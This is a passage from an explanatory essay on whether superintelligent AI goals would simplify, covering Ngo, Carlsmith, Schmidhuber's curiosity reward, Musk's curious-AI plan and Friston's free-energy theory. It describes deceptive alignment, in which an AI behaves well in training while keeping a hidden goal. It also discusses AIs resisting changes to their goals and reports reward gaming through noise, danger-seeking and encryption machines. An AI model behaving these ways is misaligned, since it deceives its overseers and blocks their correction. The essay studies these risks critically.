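Ngo argues that training might not stop this drift. An AI that made squiggles instead of doing its job would lose reward, but an AI might understand that it is in training and behave well so that people will trust it, while planning to pursue its own goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such an AI would behave the same way whether it ultimately wanted a thousand things or just one, so reward would no longer preserve the details of its goal, and even a slight pressure toward simplicity could gradually remove them. The AI could become steadily more misaligned without any change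 in its behaviour.

But the same pressure could instead delete the deceptive AI's hidden goal. That AI reasons from its hidden goal to the conclusion that it should get high reward, and from there to good behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that an AI that does nothing in training except get reward might lose the unused machinery for wanting anything else, and end up wanting reward for its own sake. It's hard to know which outcome is simpler, because a capable planner can work out from almost any long-term goal that it should get reward. It may not need to store that conclusion, so replacing the hidden goal with a goal of reward might not make the AI any simpler.

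Another difficulty, which Carlsmith points out, is that an AI that expects training to simplify its goal has much less reason to pretend to cooperate, because the goal it is trying to protect won't survive. So the drift seems to require an AI that is clever enough to deceive its trainers but doesn't foresee what training will do to its goal.

Ngo's favourite objection is that AIs would resist the drift. Changing an agent's goal usually makes the agent less likely to achieve it, so an AI with any choice would try to keep its goals, even if that left it less intelligent. Ngo notes that this objection applies however intelligent the AI becomes. It probably matters most once AIs have a say in their own training or design their successors, since an AI in ordinary training can't simply refuse a change to its weights. People would also try to prevent the drift, for example by inspecting a network's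 internals, but Ngo doesn't want to rely on them succeeding.

Ngo uses utilitarians as a human comparison. They think the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. Some count many different goods as welfare, while simpler versions count only satisfied preferences or only pleasure. Extreme hedonists talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most happiness. If the best arrangement turned out to be a small brain circuit, these hedonists would be squiggle maximizers of a sort.

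Ngo finds it somewhat worrying that sympathy for this kind of utilitarianism correlates with intelligence. Commenters replied that pure hedonism is a rare view among philosophers, that people who claim to hold it may still raise families and listen to complex music, and that the range of human intelligence is too narrow for us to infer much from it about superintelligence. These replies seem right, but the example still shows that a mind can simplify its goals just by thinking about them.

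### Shorter descriptions of the same goal

Compressing a description normally preserves the thing it describes. One commenter gave the example of a crude AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. It has no concept of evenness, so it stores a yes or no for each number, which takes 10 bits. Then it becomes more intelligent and stores "pick an even number" instead, which might take only 3 bits. The commenter pointed out that the goal hasn't changed. The AI will accept the same numbers, and its goal has a shorter description only because the AI has a better language.

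Ngo replied that the new language may have no convenient way to express the old goal. Someone who thinks the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. To keep this goal after learning astronomy, they would have to imagine a world with different laws of physics, in which the photographs from space are fakes. It's much simpler to adopt a similar goal that makes sense, such as going into space or reaching the poles. Ngo thinks the same kind of thing happens when a concept turns out to be merely messy. Air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, but it's unclear how far the proportions or the pressure can vary before it stops being air. Someone with a goal about air might find it simpler to care about gases in general.

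The flat-earth case shows that learning can force a goal to change, and the commenter accepted that several old goals might turn into the same new one. But it doesn't show that goals change toward squiggles. Going into space and reaching the poles are quite different goals, and neither is anything like tiling the universe. The air case is weaker. People who want air in a room generally want to breathe it, so the details of the messy definition matter to them, and they wouldn't accept chlorine just because "gas" is a neater category.

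The argument may also rely on two meanings of "compressed". Another commenter wrote an agent's evaluation of the world as

U(f(o)),

where o is what the agent observes, f turns observations into features such as "dog", and U gives the features a score. The features are compressed in the sense that a handful of them can stand in for millions of pixels. But f may need an enormous number of weights, because recognising dogs is hard. A compact feature can therefore come from a very complicated function, and a goal about dogs would inherit the complication.

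Ngo had earlier told the same commenter that the representation of a dog should include everything the agent needs to use the concept, such as its representations of fur and noses. Otherwise any concept with its own neuron would count as equally simple. That seems fair, but it weakens his argument further, because by this measure many concepts that only an intelligent mind can have are complicated. Becoming more intelligent therefore needn't make a mind's concepts simpler.

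The commenter also doubted that working with small regions leads to an interest in small things. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small detectors at every location in a picture, but their later layers respond to large structures, such as whole dogs.

### Intelligence adds detail too

Smarter animals don't seem to have simpler goals. A dog's goals look more complex than a paramecium's, and a human's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact understanding of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems whose statements they couldn't follow. Each thing a mind represents might take fewer bits while the whole collection keeps growing. A smarter mind might also represent some very simple goals that a duller one couldn't, but it could represent new complicated ones just as easily.

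Ngo himself raised the related problem that compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but deriving the boiling point of water from it would take a long time. Humans and language models store many facts that they could in principle work out, and even a superintelligence would save time by doing the same. The compact theory is then stored in addition to the facts, so learning it can increase the total amount stored.

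For this reason, Ngo replaced compression with "systematicity". A mind is systematic to the extent that it arranges its representations in a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top that it could use to rederive the ones below. His example is a park ranger who knows many facts about the animals in her park and then learns evolutionary theory. She keeps the facts because she still needs them every day, but she can now recognise some odd behaviour as costly signalling and make better guesses about a species that has just moved into the park. Ngo admits he can't rigorously show that more intelligent minds become more systematic, but he offers an analogy with well-run organisations, which settle disputes by appealing to a higher authority that follows predictable principles.

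This change weakens the original argument considerably. If an AI organises its goals as the ranger organises her facts, it might keep a thousand particular values and add a few principles that explain them. The outcome then depends on what the AI does when a principle conflicts with a particular value. It might revise the principle, as a ranger might revise her theory after seeing a bird that seemed to contradict it. Or it might discard the value, as a hedonist may decide that honesty never mattered for its own sake because his theory has no separate place for it. An AI would drift toward squiggles only if it nearly always reasoned like the hedonist.

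Ngo has since questioned whether we should think of goals as sums. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he suggests that an agent may instead have a detailed model of how it wants the world to be. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral can't judge it by adding points for the stonework and the windows, because the parts have to fit together. They may not be able to say which of two failed cathedrals is better. They keep moving toward their ideal, like a rocket that corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

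Ngo calls this idea inchoate. If advanced AIs do have goals of this kind, simplifying those goals wouldn't obviously turn them into a desire to make as many tiny objects as possible. An ideal could still be orderly, such as a perfectly symmetrical garden, but an AI that wanted one garden would have no reason to cover the universe with them.

### Yudkowsky's odds

In his replies to Ngo, Yudkowsky put much less weight on simplicity. His main point was that the thing the AI wants has no value, even from a very broad-minded point of view. Nickel squiggles the size of a solar system or giant mechanical clocks would illustrate this just as well as molecular squiggles.

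He does think small squiggles are a natural guess, but his reason is that they use little material. Many possible goals give a point for each object of some kind, and an AI with such a goal would make each object as small as it could while still getting the point. From a tonne of steel it could make a thousand one-kilogram squiggles or a million one-gram ones.

When Ngo asked for a number, Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before. He guessed that about 1 in 4 uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, and thought this was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of 10 or 100. He also said it wouldn't shock him if AIs had goals far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution did, and some of these might survive the AI's reflection on them, though he thinks they are much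 less likely to survive than to appear. Or random detail might enter an early version of the AI's process for reflecting on its goals and become fixed.

An AI with complicated goals could still make the world repetitive. For example, an AI might have a thousand different wants, 999 of which it can fully satisfy using a single planet, while the last is for as many squiggles as possible. A full description of its goals would be very long, but it would turn nearly everything outside that planet into squiggles. One of Ngo's commenters similarly suggested that a single part of an AI's motivation could produce this result if it adds up in the right way. This argument doesn't need any pressure toward simple goals, so it avoids most of the objections to Ngo's reconstruction.

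### How much a simpler goal would save

The compression argument also assumes that simpler goals have an advantage in training, and Carlsmith tries to estimate how large it is. He mostly measures simplicity by the number of weights a network uses for something, and he describes two ways it could matter. It could contribute to reward, because a network that uses fewer weights for its goal has more left for its tasks. Or it could be an extra criterion, a bias in training that is independent of reward. He finds the first explanation more compelling, though he allows that experiments may support the second.

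If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, then honesty takes at most about a million weights. Replacing a goal of honesty with a goal that takes one weight would free at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even that is far too high, because the model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand people. Training only has to add something like a pointer that directs the model to pursue a concept it already has. It isn't clear why pointing to a complicated concept should take more bits than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of beauty that is imperfect and impermanent. Perhaps the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, so that pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits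 to write and the second takes 17, so the simpler goal saves 13 bits.

Carlsmith also gives a more general limit. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept a different label, so an efficient labeling scheme needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. At one weight per bit, moving from a goal with a typical label to the simplest possible goal saves at most 50 weights out of a trillion. Fifty extra weights would cancel that saving, and Carlsmith notes that an AI that hides its goal could need extra weights to work out when to hide it and when to act on it.

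If simplicity matters because it frees up weights, freeing 50 of them can hardly affect the reward. But if training has a separate bias toward simplicity, a few bits could matter a lot. Under a rule that halved a goal's chances for every extra bit, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training follows any such rule. He also warns against using "simpler" to mean "more likely to begin with", the sense in which "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Simplicity in that sense can't explain why training would favour a goal.

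Other pressures could also outweigh a small saving. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions pressure for speed, which might favour a mix of habits for particular situations over one general goal, because habits require less reasoning.

Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal available to an AI that knows physics. If training selects strongly for simplicity, regardless of the path it takes, an AI trained to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and observes that human goals have an intelligible connection to reproduction, which evolution selected for. Perhaps concepts that come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, in which case the AI might want gold instead. But that would also make the goal its designers intended more likely, since that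 goal comes up constantly in training.

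## The case for curiosity and compression progress as final values

Ngo's argument depends on an AI's goals becoming simple by accident. Schmidhuber would deliberately build compression into an agent's reward, but the agent would earn that reward only when it found a short description of something that had looked complicated.

### How the reward works

Schmidhuber builds the agent from four parts. A memory stores everything the agent observes and does. A compressor keeps learning to encode this record in fewer bits. It might be a neural network that predicts parts of the record from other parts. A third part measures how much the compressor improves and gives a proportional reward. A reinforcement learner then picks the actions with the highest expected reward over the agent's life.

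For one round of learning the reward is

C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h),

where h is the whole record so far, p(t) is the compressor before the round and p(t+1) is the compressor after it. C is the cost in bits of encoding the record with a given compressor, including the bits that store the compressor itself.

Suppose a robot watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and records each second whether it is on. The lamp repeats an eight-second pattern, but the robot hasn't detected it yet, so the record takes up 1,000 bits. Then the robot's compressor finds the pattern, and 60 bits are enough to store the pattern, the rule for repeating it and the number of seconds. The robot's reward is the 940 bits saved. Watching for another hour brings almost no further reward, because the improved compressor already predicts the lamp. If coin tosses control the lamp, the robot never gets any reward, because no compressor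 can shrink the record much below 1,000 bits.

Schmidhuber's rule compares the old and new compressors on the same record, and this detail matters. Suppose a designer instead rewarded the robot for lowering the average number of bits in each second of its notes. This small change would give the robot a reason to seek out blank walls. After 1,000 coin tosses, which take 1 bit each, it could stare at a familiar blank wall for 1,000 seconds and bring the average down to about half a bit without learning anything. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the robot would get no reward for this, because the old compressor encodes the wall in as few bits as the new one.

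Over the agent's whole life, most of the terms in these rewards cancel. The total is roughly

(bits each observation cost when it arrived, added up) − (bits the whole record costs at the end).

An agent rewarded for compression progress gains little from tidy shelves, which it can already describe briefly, or from static on a screen, which it can't learn to describe more briefly. The most rewarding observations look random at first but turn out to have a short explanation. The drive therefore favours worlds that the agent can learn about, whether or not they are tidy. It would also give a robot no reason to preserve a rainforest once the robot had learned what it could there.

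Schmidhuber calls data beautiful if the observer can encode them in few bits, and interesting only while the observer is still learning to encode them better. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen should therefore look beautiful to that person, but it can become boring once they stop learning to encode it better.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes an environment where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, which shows that it can come to expect reward from places it has never visited. An agent rewarded for low surprise would do better to leave all the boxes shut.

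### Science, music and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks this one drive explains much of what people do when they aren't hungry or cold. Physicists look for short laws that let them encode many observations in few bits. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write and describes the motion of a great many falling objects. Einstein's theory saved further bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving. He thinks physicists run experiments to create data that obey laws they don't yet know.

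A song the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with wholly unfamiliar rhythm and harmony sounds like noise. The best song to choose next is strange enough to contain a new pattern and familiar enough for the listener to find it. Schmidhuber uses this to explain why Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop songs, and why people who have studied it tend to like it more. Older theories of beauty proposed an ideal ratio of order to complexity. His theory doesn't need one, because the best mixture depends on the listener and changes as they learn.

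His worked example of a joke is the claim that four big F's drive all living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader expects another word beginning with F, so the last word takes extra bits to store. The reader then sees how it relates to the others, the line takes fewer bits, and the reader experiences that saving as fun. A random word in the same place would have been just as unexpected but not funny, because the reader would have found no pattern.

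These are mostly stories that fit the theory, not tests of it. Schmidhuber suggested a test in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they found it. If he is right, the reward should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish once the predictions are perfect. He also cites some experimental support from Itti and Baldi, who studied a related quantity, how much an observation changes a model's beliefs. They found that it explained some patterns in human gaze better than certain earlier measures did.

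### An end for the agent, a means for its designer

Schmidhuber builds curiosity into an agent from the start because this saves computation. A sufficiently general learner would eventually work out for itself when exploring is useful, but this could take an enormous amount of computation, especially where ordinary rewards are rare. He likewise says that evolution may have given people curiosity because it helped them survive, but that it now works independently of that purpose.

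Curiosity can be a means for an agent's designer and an end for the agent. Schmidhuber compares the curiosity reward to a penalty on large weights, since a designer adds either one as a bias that usually helps. But unlike a weight penalty, the curiosity reward depends on what the agent chooses to observe. Turner's caution still applies, because a trained network might come to like unfamiliar machines rather than compression progress. An agent that explicitly planned to collect the reward would want compression progress by construction, and would keep wanting it until there was nothing left to learn.

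Schmidhuber expects some general AIs built on this principle to become scientists, artists or comedians. He thinks human artists may differ from his early programs only in degree, for example in experience and computing power. But he doesn't claim that curiosity guarantees safety. His 2010 paper assumes a fairly benign world and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could "kill the cat". In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he argues that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He expects people to give AIs many different goals, and competition for resources to decide which goals spread.

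### The encryption machine

By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber went further in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. Yudkowsky answered from the audience that science lets an agent compress its observations, but that a machine could produce much larger gains. It would encrypt a regular string of ones and zeros with a secret key, show the agent the result, and then reveal the key.

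Suppose the string is 1,000 zeros and the key is 128 random bits. The encrypted string looks like noise, so the agent needs 1,000 bits to store it, plus 128 for the key when it appears. Once it has the key, an agent that already knows the encryption method can work out that the original string was all zeros and replace the 1,000 bits with an instruction of about 20 bits to encrypt 1,000 zeros with this key. Total storage drops from 1,128 bits to 148, so the agent's reward is 980 bits. A machine that did this once a second would generate about 85 million bits of reward a day.

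An agent that wanted only compression progress would therefore have little reason to study people, or to study physics beyond what it needed to build more machines. Schmidhuber had thought of natural ways to make compression progress, such as science and art. Yudkowsky asked what would produce the most of it, which is much harder to foresee.

The machine may have to be slightly more sophisticated than this, because this one produces reward in every episode only if the compressor has to learn each key separately. If the compressor can search the whole record for a key and try it on earlier data, it has to learn this trick only once. After that, the old compressor does as well as the new one on each new episode, and the reward falls to zero. A better machine could avoid this by hiding a different kind of pattern each time. Any endless supply of puzzles with answers attached would work, even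 if the puzzles weren't about anything.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines in detail a similar objection from Steve Rayhawk. The objection uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string in which an observer with limited computing power can find no pattern. A 20-bit seed could produce about a million bits (2²⁰). Once the agent learns the seed, it can store the seed and the program in place of the million bits. Longer seeds make the compression gain arbitrarily large, but most people would find the exercise very dull.

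Looks shows that the objection depends on how the agent counts computing time. If C measures only program length, learning the seed saves nothing, because the agent could already have stored the string as a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces the beginning of the string. The same is true of the encryption machine, although trying 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. If C also adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, learning an n-bit seed saves at most about log₂ n bits, which is 7 bits when n is 128.

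Both answers assume that the agent could run the search, but as Looks points out, the theory is meant for agents that can't. Schmidhuber thanks Looks for comments in his 2010 paper, which includes a measure that penalizes running time in this way. But he also expects practical compressors to work with a fixed amount of computation per second. Such a compressor must store the whole string until the key appears, so the objection holds for agents that someone might build.

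Looks suggests weighting progress by subject, so that an AI gets no reward for compressing a pseudorandom string but some for compressing books or images of faces. He admits this is less elegant. It also loses much of the original appeal, because the designer now has to decide what is worth understanding.

His other caveat is that people's preferences between rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value a reward r after a delay t at about r/(1 + t). Economists usually assume instead that each unit of delay shrinks the value by the same fraction. Someone who can have 5 units of insight now or 8 in a minute values the later reward at 8/2 = 4, so they take the 5. Five minutes earlier, they would have valued the two at 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and 8/7 ≈ 1.14 and planned to wait. Looks concludes that people won't reliably look at a painting in the order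 that yields the most compression progress, and that they prefer art that keeps them from using up that progress too fast.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

Nobody has built Yudkowsky's machine for an AI, but simpler curiosity rewards have gone wrong in a related way. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. But noise always produces large errors, so an agent could keep earning reward from it without learning anything. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction.

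Suppose an agent's error on a puzzle is 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 over five visits, while its error on a screen of static stays at 8. Rewarding the agent for its error on each visit would give it a total of 20 for the puzzle and 40 for the static, whereas rewarding it for the fall in error would give it 8 for the puzzle and nothing for the static.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the error version by training agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, with no reward except the error in predicting what would come next. The agents often did well at the games anyway, partly because dying sends an agent back to the start, which it has already learned to predict, so it earns more reward by staying alive. The researchers then put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. These agents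 also earned a reward for reaching the end of the maze. Some still learned to get there, but the television slowed their learning drastically.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also from 2018, Burda and colleagues changed what the agent had to predict. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the agent learns to predict them. The right answer never depends on chance, so the error mostly reflects how unfamiliar the screen is. With this error added as a bonus to the game's own rewards, their agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare, compared with a human average of 4,753.

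Once this agent had collected all the points it reliably could, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggested that it did this because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience. The reward for novelty had produced something like a taste for danger, which the designers hadn't asked for and which has nothing to do with order.

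Researchers now use similar bonuses to train language models. In *CDE*, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models extra reward for answers with high perplexity, meaning text to which the model itself assigned low probability, and for answers on which several estimates of value disagreed. Scores on a difficult mathematics competition were about 3 points higher than with standard training. This shows that rewarding the unfamiliar can help a model find correct answers, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would seek out the unfamiliar when doing so no longer helped.

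### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk has made curiosity the centre of a plan for AI safety. In July 2023, soon after founding his company xAI, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes his reason, that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

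Musk defended the idea in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with this mission would want to see how humanity develops. He said that eliminating people would make room for only slightly more robots, all of them alike, and would destroy the information associated with humanity. He called these probabilities, not certainties, and said that humans wouldn't control something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

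Musk repeated the hope in October 2026 on a podcast by the biographer Walter Isaacson. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that an AI full of curiosity about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to other planets. Isaacson told Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, that he had started the series to press the builders of AI on its dangers.

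Musk compares people with rocks, but an AI would have other options. Patel asked why it wouldn't be more interested in something else it could make from the same atoms. When Musk replied that identical robots would be dull, Patel suggested the AI could make a million different kinds. He imagined it leaving humans on Earth while the robots got their own star systems. That would be far better than extinction, but people would survive only as long as the AI found them worth the space. Under Schmidhuber's formula, they would become less interesting as the AI came to understand them, and meanwhile they would have to compete with encryption machines for its interest.

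An AI can also increase its understanding by changing the world so that there is less to understand. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, observes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Curiosity could turn into a preference for a simple world in this way if the AI wants to have understood everything, though an AI that wants to keep learning would have no use for such a world.

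The truth-seeking half of the plan also has problems. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so someone can be rigorous about physics without having good values. Musk answered that these scientists couldn't escape the systems they were in. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that seeking truth makes anyone kinder. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free humans aren't an efficient way to produce truths.

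They also argue that nobody knows how to give an AI such a goal. In 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" after the company instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. The episode shows that a simple instruction can have unwanted effects. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would pursue if training rewarded it for learning.

### Scott Alexander's objections

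The most detailed criticism of Musk's plan is *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a maximally curious AI would be bad for people, just as scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies. He also argues that nobody could reliably build such an AI.

A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might make half of humanity happy and the other half miserable as a control group. Even if it chose to study happy people, it would eventually learn what it wanted to know. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Keeping a whole society intact is also an inefficient way to study people. The AI might do better to dissect a few thousand of them and then run simulations that need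 few resources. After a thousand years, it might decide that intelligent lizard-people would be more interesting than humans.

These objections are strongest if curiosity is the AI's only goal. Parents are often very curious about their children, but they don't dissect them, because they also love them. Alexander agrees that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it wasn't the entire plan for keeping people safe.

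His other argument is that training can't pick out the right kind of curiosity. Suppose Musk rewards an AI for acting curious and punishes it when it doesn't, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Several different goals would produce this behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and could later make sure that it did by emptying the solar system. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children. Or it might judge how interesting things are by their complexity, and replace people with random noise.

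Alexander calls the last of these exaggerated, but it is close to what happened with the television in the maze. The AI that empties the solar system has the preference for a simple world that Schmidhuber's formula avoids. An AI might therefore want static, emptiness or an endless supply of encrypted zeros, depending on how it defines curiosity. Its trainers might not notice the difference while it was still exploring Guatemala.

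Musk also avoided explicit morality because he worried that teaching an AI to be good would make it easy for the AI to flip to the opposite, an idea known as the Waluigi effect. Alexander sees little evidence for this effect and points out that curiosity could flip too, producing an AI that would prefer boring things and sterilise the Earth to replace its cities with moon dust.

He recommends building AIs that follow orders, although he concedes that researchers can't yet reliably give an AI any goal. Today's models do office work, so companies can at least test whether they obey. A curious AI might find insects more interesting than the work. Obedience would also let people correct a mistake. If Musk ordered an obedient AI to be as curious as possible and it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop.

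## The case that agents already act to minimise surprise

Schmidhuber's agents seek compression progress because a designer chose to reward it. According to a theory from neuroscience, no designer is needed, because anything that stays alive already acts to keep its observations predictable. If that were true of every agent, an AI would prefer predictable observations however its makers trained it.

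The neuroscientist Karl Friston reviewed this theory in *The free-energy principle* (2010). The theory starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a few of the states it might get into. Friston's example is a fish. Living fish are nearly always in water, so being out of water is improbable for a fish, which is what high surprise means in the technical sense. A fish that kept leaving the water would have a high average surprise and would soon die. To stay alive, an organism has to keep its average surprise low over the long run.

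An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston's *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010) explains that it can work with free energy instead:

free energy = surprise + error in the organism's guess about what caused its sensations.

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by improving its guess, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action. Researchers call this account of behaviour active inference.

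### A prior that works as a goal

In active inference, an agent's preferences are prior expectations about what it will observe. Suppose a lizard can observe only that it is warm or that it is cold, and its model gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Being warm then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and being cold has a surprise of 3.32 bits. The lizard would be warm 20% of the time in the shade and 80% of the time on a sunny rock, so its average surprise would be

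- shade: 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 3.32 ≈ 2.69 bits
- rock: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32 ≈ 0.79 bits.

The lizard goes to the rock. An expected-utility maximiser would do the same if it assigned a utility of −0.15 to being warm and −3.32 to being cold.

The same prior also acts as an ordinary bias when the lizard judges its own temperature. Suppose its skin sends a faint signal that is twice as likely if the lizard is cold as if it is warm. The prior odds were 9 to 1 in favour of warm, and the signal halves them to 4.5 to 1, so the lizard still gives a probability of about 0.82 to being warm. The prior that makes the lizard seek warmth also inclines it to believe that it is warm. Turner and Ngo disagree about whether a bias in training could turn into a goal. In this simple version of active inference, no such change is needed, because the bias and the goal are the same term.

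But the theory doesn't imply that agents want an orderly world. Any utility function u can be rewritten as a prior by giving each observation a probability proportional to 2 to the power u, as long as the probabilities can add up to 1. With such a prior, an AI that wanted as many species as possible would find a bare planet extremely surprising and would minimise its surprise by growing forests.

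Organisms get some of their priors from evolution. *The Markov blankets of life* describes hypothetical animals that can't swim and have no expectations about water. A river attracts them at first, because going in would resolve their uncertainty about what would happen. Some drown. After a few generations of natural selection, their relatives expect that creatures like them are not found in water, so they stay away from the bank.

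### The dark room

The best-known objection is that an agent that wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there, whereas real animals play and explore. If the lizard stayed in a deep burrow where it is always cold, its sensations would never change, so their entropy would be zero.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. The lizard expects to be warm, so its surprise in the burrow is 3.32 bits at every moment. The rock's temperature varies, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, but the lizard's average surprise there is only 0.79 bits, so it leaves the burrow. Cave animals stay because they have different expectations.

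This reply solves the puzzle about the room, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any behaviour. Thornton shows this with imaginary robots that film football matches. Each robot minimises surprise but assigns probabilities in its own way, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One robot's model treats blobs as normal, so it does nothing. Another's treats smooth patches of colour as improbable, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

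Friston answers that in any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and that natural selection or a robot designer would choose it. Clark objects that many different animals live in the same wood, and it's hard to see which is optimal. Friston also accepts that part of the theory is tautological, since agents that frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. He compares this to the tautology in natural selection, and says the substance of the theory is its explanation of how organisms manage to stay in unsurprising states.

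### Desires under another name

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection in a sharper form. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in a dark room could accurately predict their hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Prediction alone gives them no reason to get up and eat. A defender of the theory could reply that people predict they won't stay in dark rooms, but could equally explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this kind of explanation to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as either false or empty.

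When a prediction doesn't match the world, an agent can change either one. A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking could fetch some water or drop the prediction. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that the choice depends on how much confidence, or "precision", the agent gives each prediction. Some optimistic predictions about the body, such as having enough glucose in the blood, come with high confidence from birth, so the agent acts until they come true. A hunger striker temporarily gives social expectations more confidence than bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues conclude that goals and predictions do not differ in any essential way.

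In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond that a prediction is only optimistic relative to what someone wants. A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for most people, but an ascetic might hope for a day alone. They object that the theory is "smuggling in desires after all". They also describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out, and so brings less cash and asks friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions drove action the way the theory requires, this prediction should make the person drink more.

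Another reply is that an agent leaves the room because exploring now helps it predict better later. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent that minimises free energy far into the future favours actions it expects to learn from. This account improves on the simple theory and makes testable predictions about, for example, eye movements. But it doesn't seem to explain why a terminally ill patient would take the exciting trip they had always wanted, since they have little time left to use what they learn. Seth and colleagues describe the free-energy principle as a framework, not a directly testable hypothesis.

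Sun and Firestone's charge seems right when the aim is to predict what an AI will want. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that active inference can run without any prior preferences, in which case it only improves the agent's picture of the world. A human leaves the dark room because of the added preferences. So someone who knew only that an AI minimised surprise couldn't say whether it would preserve a rainforest or clear it. They would also need to know its prior preferences, that is, its goals.

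The theory does predict a liking for order if the prior comes from the agent's own experience. The agent then expects only what is familiar, so it has a reason to make the world repeat itself. Friston's reply to the dark-room objection no longer helps, because an agent that stayed in the room long enough would learn to expect darkness.

### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents of this kind. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent earns the reward

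r = log p(s),

where s is the state it has just reached and p is a model of the states it has visited so far in the same episode. The reward is the negative of the surprise. The agent then adds s to its record and refits the model before acting again. The screen of static that distracted the curious agents would repel this one, because its pictures never become familiar.

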